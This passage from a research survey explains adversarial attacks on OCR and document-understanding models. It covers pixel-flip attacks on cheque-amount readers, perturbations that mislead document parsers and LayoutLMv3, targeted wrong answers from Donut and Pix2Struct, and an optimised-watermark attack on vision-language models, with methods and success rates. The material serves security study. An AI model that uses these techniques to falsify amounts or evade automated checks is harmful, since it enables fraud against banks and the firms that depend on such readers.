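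Binarisation should also remove subtler changes to the ink. Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial Ink*, change each pixel in proportion to its own value, so blank paper stays blank and only the density of the ink varies. They suggest that this could alter how a classifier reads dates or numerical quantities while the writing still looks natural. On a cheque, however, a threshold would turn almost all of the ink solid black, whether it had been lightened or darkened.

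An attacker therefore has to flip whole pixels, so the natural limit on an attack is the number of pixels flipped (an L0 limit). A black dot in the middle of white paper is easy to see, but the same dot on the edge of a pen stroke looks like slightly uneven ink. The attacker also can't test every combination, because an image of 50,000 pixels, about the size of the handwritten amounts in one of the tests, allows roughly 10⁴⁰ different sets of ten flips.

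### How SCAR chooses pixels

Balkanski and colleagues designed an attack called SCAR that builds up the set one pixel at a time. For each candidate pixel p, it submits a copy of the image with that pixel flipped and measures the gain:

gain(p) = F(x)ᵧ − F(x with p flipped)ᵧ

Here F(x)ᵧ is the model's confidence in the correct reading y. A positive gain means that the flip lowered this confidence. The attack flips the pixel with the largest gain and repeats the process on the new image until the reading changes or the budget runs out. A targeted version instead measures how much each flip raises confidence in the chosen wrong answer.

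The plain form of this search, which Balkanski and colleagues call Vanilla-SCAR, needs one query for every pixel at every step. SCAR considers only pixels on the boundary between black and white, so it needs fewer queries and its changes are harder to notice. Pixels with a large gain usually have a neighbour with a large gain, and pixels that were useless at one step tend to be useless at the next. SCAR therefore starts each new step with the neighbours of the last pixel it flipped and with pixels that recently had large gains. It searches more widely only if none of these pixels has a gain that reaches a threshold, set at 0.1 in the tests.

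A small example with invented numbers shows the saving. A model reads a handwritten 4 with a confidence of 0.90, and the digit has 400 boundary pixels. SCAR tries them all, and four of the results are:

| Flipped pixel | Confidence in 4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| C, next to B | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| D, elsewhere on the digit | 0.77 | 0.13 |

SCAR flips B, which leaves the confidence at 0.74. It then tests the pixels around B (at most eight) and D, because flipping D worked well in the first search. Flipping C now lowers the confidence to 0.51, a drop of 0.23. This is a larger drop than flipping C alone produced, because a network's response to two flips is not simply the sum of its responses to each. SCAR flips C as well. The two steps have taken at most 409 queries, compared with about 800 for two full searches of the boundary.

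Choosing the best pixel at each step doesn't guarantee a small change overall. Balkanski and colleagues prove that, against some simple classifiers, SCAR has to flip a number of pixels proportional to image size for most images.

### SCAR on characters, amounts and printed words

Balkanski and colleagues compared SCAR with two earlier black-box attacks before they turned to bank software. SimBA flips a random pixel and keeps the change if it lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer. Pointwise scatters black and white specks over the image until the model errs, then restores as many pixels as it can without losing the error. The limit on flips was one fifth of the average number of ink pixels per character, so a six-character string drawn with 600 ink pixels allowed 20 flips.

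| Reader | SCAR | Pointwise | SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | close to 100% | about 85% | about 40% |
| LeNet5, an early convolutional design, handwritten letters | close to 100% | about 98% | about 65% |
| LSTM with CTC, handwritten cheque amounts | close to 100% | high | under 20% |

Flipping seven of the 784 pixels was enough for 80% of the digits. SimBA used few queries, but on the amounts it spread its flips over several digits, so no single digit changed enough. Pointwise also used few queries on the amounts, but it altered more pixels than SCAR. Vanilla-SCAR usually needed slightly fewer flips than SCAR, but it used many more queries and left more visible noise.

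The images showed amounts from real cheques at a Uruguayan bank. Balkanski and colleagues trained their own reader on 2,009 of them, and it scored 85.7% on the test images, a result they say would have won a 2014 competition on the same data. The reader used only the amount in figures and had no amount in words to check it against.

Printed text was also fragile. Balkanski and colleagues attacked 100 four-letter words that Tesseract had read correctly, and counted an attack as successful only if Tesseract then returned a different English dictionary word. Flipping a single pixel was enough for around half of the words. SCAR's results include "hail" read as "fail", "full" as "fall" and "deep" as "sleep". According to their full list, SCAR changed 76 of the 100 words. Pointwise had the highest success rate on this test.

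The single-pixel result depends partly on the small type. Balkanski and colleagues drew the words in Arial at size 15, where a stroke is probably only a pixel or two wide, so one flip can open or close a gap in a letter. Their dictionary also accepts words that would look odd in most sentences, such as "lo" for "lost" and "ed" for "aged". The test still shows that Tesseract can misread a word without much noise. When SCAR attacked "idle", which became "die" after five steps, most flips raised Tesseract's confidence in the correct word, so an attacker has to find the few pixels that cause a misreading.

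### Two readings that must agree

The figures on a cheque are the "courtesy amount", written for convenience, and the words are the "legal amount" (BankersOnline, *Courtesy Amount Recognition (CAR)*, 2025). If they conflict, the words normally determine the amount. Under the Iowa Code's *Contradictory terms of instrument* (2026), part of the Uniform Commercial Code, "words prevail over numbers".

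Because the software that Balkanski and colleagues attacked compares the readings of two independent models, both have to return the same wrong amount.

On an unaltered cheque, each model usually assigns almost all the probability to the true amount. Other amounts have tiny probabilities or don't appear in the output at all, so searching for a wrong amount that is already fairly likely under both models usually fails. The simultaneous attack therefore works in three stages.

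The attack first runs untargeted SCAR on each field to reduce confidence in the true amount, so that other amounts start to appear. It then compares the two fields' lists of possible amounts and selects a target. Finally, it runs targeted SCAR on both fields, starting from the images altered in the first step, and puts the resulting fields back into the cheque image.

To select the target, the attack takes the lower of the two models' confidences for each wrong amount and picks the amount for which this number is highest:

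target = the amount i ≠ y that maximises min( F_C(i), F_L(i) )

F_C is the model for the figures, F_L the model for the words, and y the true amount. Suppose that a cheque is for $401 and the weakened fields give these invented confidences:

| Wrong amount | Figures | Words | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $407 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| $701 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| $901 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

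The attack's target amount is $701. Adding the confidences would favour $407, but the words model gives that amount almost no probability, so the words would probably cause the last stage to fail.

### The results on bank software

The software read a cheque for $401 as $701, with a confidence of at least 80% in both fields. It also read $562 as $862, $72 as $92 and $2 as $3. Each error changes the first digit and the matching word, and increases the amount. But the attack selects whichever wrong amount is easiest to reach, and a decrease would also have counted as a success. Balkanski and colleagues don't report how many of the 19 amounts went up. An attacker who needed a larger amount, or one particular amount, would have succeeded at most 17.1% of the time with this procedure, and possibly much less often.

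Because the sample has only 111 cheques, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 25%, even if those cheques were typical of the ones banks receive.

The software might also have been unsure about some of the 19 cheques and sent them to a person for checking. Balkanski and colleagues call a misreading "high confidence" if both models give the wrong amount at least 50% confidence. They report that 76.5% of the successful attacks met this standard. No whole number of cheques out of 19 gives that percentage, but 13 out of 17 does. The number of high-confidence errors was therefore probably between 13 and 15, or 12% to 14% of all the cheques they attacked.

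A bank may also require a confidence score above 50%. According to Global Bank's *About CAR/LAR*, a help page for a cheque-scanning application, the software compares the two amounts, calculates a confidence score and checks it against a set threshold. If the score is high enough, the amount appears on the screen for the user to review and the application is ready for the next cheque. An altered cheque read with 80% confidence would pass a threshold of 75% but not one of 90%.

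In the high-confidence cases, the attack flipped an average of about 12 pixels in the figures and 15 in the words, on images 1,000 pixels wide. If such an image shows a six-inch cheque, all 27 pixels together cover less than one square millimetre. Finding them took an average of 1,615 queries for the figures and 8,757 for the words, or more than 10,000 per cheque. The words probably needed more because they fill a longer part of the image and have more boundary pixels to try. These averages leave out the failed attacks, so each usable cheque took more queries than this on average. Balkanski and colleagues had limited access to the software and paid a significant price per query.

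SCAR fooled their own figures-only reader nearly 100% of the time, but the bank software only 17.1% of the time. They attribute the difficulty of fooling the bank software to its two separate readings, and the double reading does seem to have helped a great deal. But that software also differed in its models and training, and they don't give a success rate for one field alone, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from the second reading. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that checks around a model often protect better than a more robust model, and the cheque result is consistent with that view.

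No independent group seems to have repeated the test. Balkanski and colleagues don't name the suppliers, which would make an exact repetition hard. Co-author Yaron Singer also headed Robust Intelligence, which was building an "AI Firewall" to protect models from mistakes and stood to gain from evidence that commercial models are fragile. That makes the lack of a replication more regrettable, though it is no reason to think the measurements are wrong.

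### Robust classifiers exist, but not for reading cheques

Black-and-white images don't make a classifier fragile by themselves. Balkanski and colleagues prove two theorems about binary images that establish this. In the first, they show that for images of d pixels and m classes, a linear classifier exists in which every class has at least one image that stays in its class after

d/4 − √(2d · log m) / 2

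pixel flips, wherever the flips are. For the ten digits and images of 784 pixels, this comes to about 166. The convolutional network in their test had an accuracy of 99% on clean digits, yet seven flips defeated it on most of them.

The proof uses the idea behind error-correcting codes. Each class has a template made by tossing a coin for every pixel, so any two templates differ in about half of their pixels, or about 392 out of 784. The classifier chooses the class whose template is closest to the image. If an image is identical to one template, an attacker must flip about half of the 392 differing pixels, which is d/4, or 196, before another template is equally close. The rest of the formula allows for pairs of templates that happen to differ in fewer pixels than expected.

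This classifier can't read handwriting, because its templates look like random noise. Handwritten 3s and 8s share most of their strokes, and a reader has to tell them apart by the few that differ. The theorem also guarantees robustness for only one image in each class, while a bank needs it for every customer's handwriting.

The second theorem covers typical images instead of one special image per class, but its classifier is even less useful. It has two classes and essentially checks whether more than half of the pixels are black. Balkanski and colleagues prove that a random image of d pixels, again meaning static in which each pixel is black or white by chance, withstands at least √d/8 flips on average. That is 3.5 flips for 784 pixels and 28 for 50,000. The bound grows with image size because the number of black pixels usually differs from exactly half by an amount that grows with the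 square root of the number of pixels. Cheques do not look like static, and counting a cheque's black pixels does not give its amount.

Both theorems therefore leave open whether a classifier can be highly robust and read cheques accurately. Ordinary training isn't designed to find such a classifier, because it rewards correct answers on ordinary images, not resistance to flips chosen by an attacker.

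### Later work on cheques and identity documents

The cheque results are for software from 2020, and suppliers may have changed their models since then. Later papers often mention cheques without attacking a bank's reader. Bayram and Barner, for example, list bank cheques as an application but tested their attack on classifier networks. *Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes adding text to an image so faintly that a hurried person misses it while OCR software still reads it. It mentions manipulating the amount or name on a cheque as a possible use but doesn't test this.

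The 2020 test also ended with the software's output, before any further checks a bank might make. In U.S. Bank's *Mobile SinglePoint Demo*, for example, business customers receive a list of exceptions, including cheques with an "Amount Mismatch", and can look at the image before deciding whether to pay. The sample entries have "Pay" as the default decision, so in a set-up like this the warning helps mainly if someone acts on it. Signature checks are a separate obstacle with their own weaknesses. *Robotic and Generative Adversarial Attacks in Offline Writer-independent Signature Verification* (2022) reports that signatures copied by robots or produced by a generative network fooled a verification system, and that further training on those examples then protected it.

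Research on identity documents has paid more attention to forgery than to misreading. In a forgery the text itself is false, so software can read it perfectly and still accept false information. *Deep Learning-based Forgery Attack on Document Images* (2021) describes submitting images of ten forged identity cards with edited text to document-authentication services from Baidu, Tencent and Megvii. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, also cites work on presentation attacks, in which a person shows the camera a copy or a screen instead of the real document. The attack by Xu, Feng and colleagues on Baidu's identity-card reader remains the closest equivalent to the cheque test, but it needed obvious noise.

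Banks and researchers have started to use vision-language models on cheques. *Check Field Detection Agent (CFD-Agent)* (Halder, Tong and Wu, 2025), a study from U.S. Bank, used such models to locate the signature, the two amounts and other fields on 110 cheques without special training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares commercial and open models on 750 computer-generated cheques with controlled changes in appearance. Those changes were not designed to mislead any particular model, so the results don't measure resistance to an attack. The models in that study also return a single amount, so there is no second reading to compare it with.

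Asking one model for both the amount in words and the amount in figures may not restore the old safeguard. *CARLAR Influence* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on cheques with the figures hidden and the words visible. When asked for both amounts, GPT-4.1 still gave matching answers on 73.7% of the cheques and Claude on 49.0%. The answers matched much less often when the words were hidden and the figures were visible. The models may be inferring the missing figures from the words, though agreement alone doesn't prove it. If they also do this when the figures are merely hard to read, the two answers would no longer be independent evidence of the amount, and the bank could miss a real discrepancy. The study did not include an adversarial attack, so it doesn't establish whether an altered amount in words would also change a model's reading of clearly visible figures.

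## What makes a document extraction system return wrong content?

A document extraction system can read every character on a page correctly and still return the wrong content. For example, it might read an invoice's $900 subtotal and $1,080 total correctly but return 900 as the total. Besides reading characters, the system has to find the blocks of text, put them in order and match each value to its label. An attacker can target any of these steps.

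### From a page to an answer

Most systems start with layout detection, in which a model draws a box around each paragraph, table, heading and figure. The system then decides the reading order, so that the left column of a two-column page comes before the right. A recogniser reads the text in each box. Finally, a model may match words to fields such as "invoice number" and "total", or answer questions about the page.

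*MinerU2.5* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an open document parser of the same name that works in two steps. The layout step shrinks the page to a thumbnail of 1,036 × 1,036 pixels and predicts the position, type, rotation and reading order of every block. The parser then cuts the blocks out of the original page and reads them at full resolution. This saves a lot of computing because the parser doesn't process blank paper in detail. But if the layout step puts no box around a paragraph, the parser never reads it, even if the print is sharp.

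Models that turn a whole page into text in one go also have this problem. El Hachem, Nassar and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Layout Priors for Robust Out-of-Distribution Visual Document Understanding*, argue that such a model must still locate and classify a block before extracting its text, although both steps happen inside one network. When the model fails to locate the block, it leaves text out, produces malformed structure or repeats itself.

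Very small marks can cause a layout failure. *How Do Document Parsers Break?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of damaging about 0.1% of a page. One erased a small area, and the other placed a mark where it would interfere with the layout, such as a thin line that makes the parser skip a line of text and join the lines above and below it. A language model then answered 975 questions from the extracted text. With a version of MinerU built from separate models, it answered 63.5% correctly on clean pages, 63.1% after the erasure and 56.2% after the layout mark. The answer was missing from the extracted text for 1.1% of the questions after the erasure and for 13.7% after the layout mark. PP-StructureV3, another parser, gave similar results. Chen, Wang and colleagues did not compute gradients, so an attacker with the model's weights could probably do more damage with the same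 area.

An OCR model can score well on accuracy and still lead to wrong answers. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026) tested OCR models in retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model answers questions using passages found by a search. On one of its eleven document types, OCR accuracy was 82.9%, but only 53.0% of the answers were right. With perfect text, all the answers were right.

### Shifting the boxes and altering the words

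Many extraction systems first run an ordinary OCR program, then pass the words it reads and the coordinates of a box around each word or line to a second model. The second model often receives the page image as well. Nguyen and Le point out that this design remains common partly because the boxes let an auditor trace a value back to its place on the page. In June 2025, they measured the effect of tampering with the words, boxes and image before the second model receives them.

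They limited the movement of a box by its overlap with the original, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a box moves sideways by a fraction s of its width, the overlap is

(1 − s) / (1 + s)

The loosest limit was an overlap of 0.6, which allows a box to shift by a quarter of its length. The box around a line 400 pixels long could be 100 pixels out of place, enough to miss the first word or two. Nguyen and Le also replaced 10% of the characters, without adding or removing any. When they altered the pixels, they moved the picture of the text along with its box, and in one version they added an effect such as blur, noise or shadow.

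Nguyen and Le moved some of the boxes at random and others using a gradient. The gradient was hard to compute because these models convert coordinates into a fixed set of codes, so Nguyen and Le trained a small network to predict a box from the model's internal description of the text. They then adjusted that description over ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), keeping the resulting boxes within the overlap limit.

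Their main results are for LayoutLMv3, a model that uses the words, the boxes and the image. The table shows how many points (out of 100) its score fell after each change to whole lines. The score is F1 for the forms in FUNSD and the receipts in CORD and SROIE, and ANLS for the questions in DocVQA. Where there are two numbers, the first is for random shifts and the second is for PGD.

| What changed | FUNSD | CORD | SROIE | DocVQA (random only) |
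|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 7.9 / 13.3 | 1.3 / 4.8 | 0.5 / 5.6 | 0.1 |
| Boxes and pixels | 16.2 / 13.2 | 3.1 / 5.0 | 0.3 / 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Boxes and pixels, with an added effect | 17.8 / 14.4 | 3.1 / 5.2 | 0.4 / 6.4 | 0.1 |
| Words (random only) | 7.3 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 34.5 |
| Boxes and words | 16.6 / 22.8 | 11.7 / 11.8 | 23.0 / 26.1 | 35.8 |
| Boxes, pixels and words | 28.9 / 29.2 | 13.2 / 18.4 | 23.4 / 28.2 | 35.4 |

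Position matters most on the forms, where a value often makes sense only next to its label. On DocVQA, moving the boxes at random made almost no difference, but replacing one character in ten lowered the score by 34.5 points. If LayoutLMv3 had only copied the altered characters into otherwise correct answers, the score would have fallen by only about 10 points, so it probably also took answers from the wrong places.

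On FUNSD, random shifts did more damage than PGD when the pixels moved with the boxes. PGD's advantage was clearest under the strictest limit, an overlap of 0.9, which allows a sideways shift of only about 5% of the box's width. Under that limit, PGD lowered LayoutLMv3's score on FUNSD by 6.5 points, compared with 0.5 for random shifts.

Using PGD to move the bounding boxes of whole lines lowered performance on FUNSD by 13.3 points, while moving the boxes of single words lowered it by only about 1.3. A misplaced line box gives every word on the line a wrong position.

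Nguyen and Le also applied the boxes they had computed for LayoutLMv3 to other models. With all three kinds of change, LayoutLMv2 lost 55.5 points on FUNSD and GeoLayoutLM lost 53.6. Random changes alone lowered these scores by 40.8 and 49.1 points, so the optimisation added 14.7 and 4.5, and the attack transferred less strongly than the total losses suggest. ERNIE-Layout never lost more than 7.5 points. Language models that received the words and boxes but no image lost between 0.8 and 7.9 points on FUNSD and SROIE. ChatGPT 4.1 mini, for example, lost 6.8 points on SROIE, compared with 4.3 for random changes.

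Anyone able to tamper with the data at that point could usually change the total directly. Nguyen and Le did not test whether an outsider could alter a page so that the OCR program itself drew the boxes in the wrong places.

### Choosing the answer to a known question

A model that answers questions directly from the page image has no OCR output to tamper with, so an attacker has to alter the pixels. In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attacked two such models, Donut and Pix2Struct. Their test set had 1,000 invoices with five questions each.

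The attacker is assumed to have the model's weights and know the exact question. The second assumption may be realistic, because software that processes invoices may ask the same question about every supplier's invoice. The attacker would still have to find out or guess the wording.

For Pix2Struct, Pintore and colleagues lowered the ordinary training loss for the wrong answer. With Donut, this loss stopped falling before the model gave the answer they wanted. They replaced it with one much like the loss that Beerens and Higham had used on TrOCR:

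L = (1/T) · Σₜ ( highest score at t − target token's score at t )

The target answer has T tokens, and a position adds nothing to the sum once its target token has the highest score.

The attack also had to work after each model preprocessed the image. Pix2Struct draws the question across the top of the page, in a strip the attacker can't alter, and both models resize the page. Pintore and colleagues rebuilt this preprocessing so that gradients could pass through it, and rounded the pixels to whole levels after every step of the attack. They then saved the altered pages and tested them on unmodified copies of the models.

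An attack that could alter the whole page produced the chosen answer to one question nearly 100% of the time on Pix2Struct and just under 80% on Donut. Donut was harder to fool even though the attack on it could change each pixel by up to 32 steps out of 255, instead of 8, and ran for 100 rounds instead of 20. Another attack changed only a square in the bottom right corner, where a stamp or logo might go. The square's sides were 15% of the page's shorter side, so it would cover about 1.6% of an A4 page. Each pixel inside it could change by up to 96 steps, which is plainly visible. This attack worked almost every time on Pix2Struct but less than 20% of the time on Donut.

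Pintore and colleagues chose stock phrases as the target answers. The target was "No Answer" for the first question, then "Unclear", "Retry", "Try later" and "I won't tell you" for the others. They say the method extends to any string, including an amount of money, but their success rates don't measure that. A false total may be harder to produce than "No Answer", because every digit has to match.

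Controlling several answers at once was much harder. If two attacks were independent and each worked almost 80% of the time, both would work about 60% of the time. The success rate against Donut for two answers was close to zero, so the changes needed for one answer must interfere with those needed for the other. The success rate against Pix2Struct fell more gradually as the number of questions rose.

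Pintore and colleagues also tried an untargeted version, which they call "Denial of Answer". A single gradient step was often enough to make the models answer one chosen question wrongly. Some of these errors may not be due to the attack, because any answer that didn't exactly match the correct one counted as a success. The models already did poorly on the clean invoices, with an ANLS of 0.51 for Pix2Struct and 0.41 for Donut.

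Neither version had much effect on the answers to questions that the attacker hadn't included in the calculation. Pintore and colleagues had hoped that altering a page to spoil several answers would spoil others too, but it didn't. An attacker who wants to make a whole document unusable without knowing what people will ask about it needs a different target.

### Attacking the image features through a watermark

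In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers, called its features, and a language model uses these features and the question to write an answer. The features are the same whatever the question, so an attacker who corrupts them may cause errors in every answer that depends on them.

Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, developed this idea on ordinary photographs. Their attack needs the weights of the vision encoder but not those of the language model. It looks for a faint perturbation that makes the features of the altered image point in a different direction from the original features. Mei and colleagues also prove that the language model can't miss the change if a simple linear layer connects the two parts and loses no information:

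‖change in the language model's input‖ ≥ σ · ‖change in the features‖

Here σ is the layer's smallest singular value, the smallest factor by which the layer can scale a change, and the proof assumes that σ is above zero. The inequality guarantees that the input will be different, but not that the answer will be wrong.

Han and colleagues applied the method to documents in October 2026 with an attack called WASP (Watermark-based Adversarial Surface Perturbation). They print the word "confidential" repeatedly and diagonally across the page in pale grey. The attack may then lighten or darken only the pixels inside the strokes of those letters. WASP does not use a model's output, unlike FAWA, which targeted the text output of a CTC reader.

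For each patch i, WASP computes a penalty from the features of the clean page, cᵢ, and those of the altered page, aᵢ:

ℓᵢ = max( 0, cos(cᵢ, aᵢ) )

The cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The attack lowers the penalty to 0, and going further has no benefit.

Averaging the penalty over all patches has a weakness. Suppose that a page has 90 background patches with a penalty of 0.1 and 10 patches around an address with a penalty of 0.8. The average is only 0.17, so the attack looks nearly finished, but the address may still be easy to read. Han and colleagues therefore group the patches, take the average penalty sᵣ in each of the R groups, and combine these averages as

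L = (1/β) · log( (1/R) · Σᵣ exp(β·sᵣ) )

With β set to 10, as in the tests, the loss in this example is 0.73, close to the penalty of the address alone. The next step gives the address group about 1,100 times as much weight as the background. For Qwen2.5-VL, the groups follow the page's layout blocks. InternVL2.5 cuts a page into square tiles and adds a thumbnail of the whole page, so each tile is a group. The full loss also includes a small penalty for visible and uneven changes.

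Grouping raised the success rate on DocVQA from 87.6% to 96.8% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 69.7% to 71.9% for InternVL2.5. Computing one altered page took an average of about 17 minutes for Qwen2.5-VL and 8 minutes for InternVL2.5.

### Is it the watermark or the optimisation?

An ordinary watermark can interfere with document reading. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?*, found that watermarks scattered over a page interfere more than centred ones, and that meaningful words interfere more than marks that only cover something. Han and colleagues' "confidential" watermark is both scattered and meaningful, so their comparison with a plain watermark is important. They also tested random noise inside the same strokes, matched to the average strength of the optimised changes.

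| Questions | Model | Plain watermark | Random noise in the strokes | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | Qwen2.5-VL | 4.01% | 5.21% | 96.81% |
| DocVQA | InternVL2.5 | 8.90% | 8.29% | 71.93% |
| TextVQA | Qwen2.5-VL | 5.68% | 5.98% | 58.31% |
| TextVQA | InternVL2.5 | 7.40% | 8.37% | 55.87% |

The percentages are shares of the questions each model answered correctly on the clean image. TextVQA asks about text in photographs rather than on document pages. The random noise did about as little harm as the plain watermark, so the damage comes from the specific changes the attack makes to the pixels rather than the amount of change.

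People could still read almost all of the altered pages. Fifteen volunteers each looked at 200 pages. They judged all of the original text readable in 97.9% of views of pages altered for Qwen2.5-VL and 97.6% for InternVL2.5, compared with 98.4% for pages with the plain watermark and 99.2% for clean pages.

Once the attack has optimised the watermark, its wording hardly matters. In a test on 200 pages, "copyright" succeeded against InternVL2.5 about as often as "confidential" did, and plain rectangles covering the same area did almost as well. Without optimisation, the rectangles caused far fewer errors than the words (2.6% compared with 9.5%), which fits Xu, Wang and colleagues' finding. The watermark's area matters more than its wording, since raising it from 2% to 10% of the page increased the success rate on InternVL2.5 from 23% to 78%.

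The watermark doesn't have to touch the text. Han and colleagues compared watermarks placed mostly on text with watermarks placed almost entirely on blank background, keeping the number of words and the area the same. Qwen2.5-VL failed on 97% of questions with the first set and 99% with the second, while InternVL2.5 failed on 64% and 22%. Han and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-VL combines information from across the page, so altered background can spoil the features of text elsewhere, while InternVL2.5 encodes each tile separately. They did not test this explanation directly, but the result rules out covering up letters as the main way WASP works.

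### When the layout fails, the text goes with it

Han and colleagues also attacked MinerU2.5, which transcribes whole pages instead of answering questions. They optimised the watermark against the features of the thumbnail that the parser uses for layout, then ran the complete parser on 1,651 pages from OmniDocBench. The normalised edit distance for text, where 0 is perfect, was 0.055 on clean pages, 0.064 with a plain watermark and 0.839 with the optimised one. A score for the structure and content of extracted tables, where 1 is perfect, was 0.810 with the plain watermark and 0.167 with the optimised one.

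To find out where the parser went wrong, they mixed the two stages on 200 pages. They let the parser take its layout from one version of a page and read the text from another:

| Layout from | Text read from | Text edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked page | Attacked page | 0.8469 |
| Clean page | Attacked page | 0.0715 |
| Attacked page | Clean page | 0.8429 |

The parser read the altered pixels almost as well as an ordinary page when it was given the correct layout. Restoring the clean pixels did not help when it still used the attacked layout. The parser found no blocks on 37 of the 200 attacked pages, and its boxes covered an average of 41% of the true content, down from 90%.

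The layout stage therefore caused nearly all the damage in this test. This doesn't show that the recognition stage is hard to fool, because Han and colleagues computed the watermark only for the thumbnail and did not try to mislead the parser when it reads the full-size blocks. But an attacker only needs to hide a block from the layout stage, after which the recogniser's accuracy makes no difference to that block.

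### Other models and other page sizes

All the success rates for WASP so far come from models whose vision encoder the attacker had. Han and colleagues also tested altered pages on models they had not used in the calculation:

| Watermark computed for | Tested on | Plain watermark | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5, 8 billion parameters | The 2-billion version | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.6, Mistral version | LLaVA-v1.6, Vicuna version | 24.2% | 66.3% |
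| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | The 3-billion version | 6.1% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | 9.5% | 12.3% |
| InternVL2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | 5.2% | 11.4% |

An attacker who knows that a firm uses some version of InternVL2.5 might therefore do well with an attack developed on a different version. Attacks don't always transfer within a model family, though, as the two versions of Qwen2.5-VL show. An attacker who doesn't know which family the firm uses would gain very little over a plain watermark.

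Resizing the page also weakened the attack, much more on Qwen2.5-VL than on InternVL2.5. Han and colleagues shrank altered pages from a smaller sample until the longer side was at most 1,280 pixels. The success rate on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 97.6% to 16.6%, compared with 9.1% for a plain watermark at that size. On InternVL2.5, it fell from 72.0% to 48.9%. At 1,920 pixels, the rates were 25.3% on Qwen2.5-VL and 67.4% on InternVL2.5.

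The difference probably comes from how the models prepare a page. Qwen2.5-VL reads most pages at close to their original size, so the attack can depend on the exact position of each pixel. InternVL2.5 always resizes the page to fit its tiles, so a watermark computed for it already works after one resizing.

An attacker can prepare for resizing by optimising the watermark for several sizes. This raised the success rate on Qwen2.5-VL at 1,280 pixels to 32.9%, but lowered it to 86.0% at the original size. On InternVL2.5, it brought the rate at 1,280 pixels back up to 63.9%. To get the best results, the attacker has to know both the model and the size of the page images that the recipient's software sends to it.

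### Destroying an output and choosing one

The three attacks differ in what the attacker must know and in how much control they get in return.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | What they must have or know | What they don't need | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Le | Boxes, words and pixels, after OCR | Access to the data inside the system; for PGD, the weights of a similar model | Control of the original page | Lower accuracy, with no choice of error |
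| Pintore and colleagues | The page image, or one corner of it | All the model's weights, its image preparation and the exact question | Access to the recipient's system | A chosen answer to one question, or a wrong one |
| Han and colleagues | The strokes of a watermark | The weights of the vision encoder and its image preparation | The question, the answer or the language model's weights | Many wrong or missing answers, with no choice of error |

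An attacker needs to know less to use WASP than to use the attack by Pintore and colleagues, because WASP only has to make the features differ from the original ones, and many changes can do that. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL gave a figure as "100,000,000 pounds" when the page showed 26,761. The attacker did not choose that number and could not have predicted it. To get a particular number, the attacker has to follow the model's computation through to each output token, and that computation depends on the question.

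Attacks are even harder without access to any model's weights, as Sun and colleagues found when they attacked DeepSeek-OCR using only the text it returned.

An attack that destroys the output can hide a document from software, but it is a poor way to steal money. Someone is likely to check an empty page or a total of 100,000,000, and a payment system that can't find an account number will probably not pay anyone.

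A fraudster would want to change one value and leave the rest correct. Pintore and colleagues' attack suits this because it left the answers to other questions mostly unchanged, so the system could return a false total with the right supplier, date and invoice number. But the fraudster would need the recipient's model, or one similar enough for the attack to transfer, and Pintore and colleagues did not test transfer.

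## Do attacks on number-plate readers work on the road?

Attacks on number-plate readers have worked on real plates, but mostly on stationary cars a few metres from the camera, and against readers whose model weights the researchers had. Success also depends heavily on the light. Attacks on image files usually succeed more often, but a driver couldn't carry out most of them because they change the picture after the camera has taken it.

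### Attacks on image files

Gu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on License Plate Recognition Systems*, attacked HyperLPR, an open-source reader for Chinese plates, using its weights and 1,150 images. They changed each plate after HyperLPR had found and cropped it, so an attacker would need access to the running system as well as the weights. They give no overall success rate, but say that with suitable settings they could alter every image so that it fooled HyperLPR.

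Many of the errors would be easy to catch, because the untargeted changes often made HyperLPR return eight or more characters for plates that have seven. The targeted attack kept the correct length and changed a single character, for example from an X to an M.

Kwon and Baek (2021) also perturbed plates in *Adv-Plate Attack*. Kalidasu and Ganapathy list its success rate as 85% and class it among attacks that work only on captured images.

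Jiamsuchon and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew much less. They submitted images of Thai plates to Tesseract and saw only its output. The attack succeeded 91% of the time when they prepared ten candidate numbers for each plate, which took less than two hours per plate on a desktop computer. Each false number differed from the true one in at least one Thai consonant, and some of these consonants look much alike. The attack was meant for a driver who would copy the change onto a real plate, but they tested it only on image files.

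In *Spot Evasion Attacks*, Qian, Ma and colleagues (2019) imitated dirt instead of using faint noise. They fixed the size and colour of a spot and searched for the best place to put it with a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly varies the best positions found so far. Because they assumed that the attacker couldn't see inside the reader, they ran the search on a substitute network trained on 2,300 pictures of single characters. Some of the errors make visual sense. For instance, a spot in the middle of a D makes it look more like a B.

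Qian and colleagues tested the spots on 60 clear pictures of single letters, ten each from A to F, and not on whole plates. Bright spots caused errors in up to 93.3% of cases, and dark spots, which look more like mud, in up to 75%. The researchers attribute the 93.3% rate to HyperLPR, but their description leaves some doubt about whether they measured it there or on the substitute model.

### What changes between a file and a road

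A change computed for individual pixels of one picture is unlikely to survive on the road. As a car approaches a camera, its plate grows in the picture and the viewing angle changes. Sun, shade and headlights alter the brightness, and movement blurs the characters. If the attacker prints the change, the printer also shifts the colours and spreads the ink.

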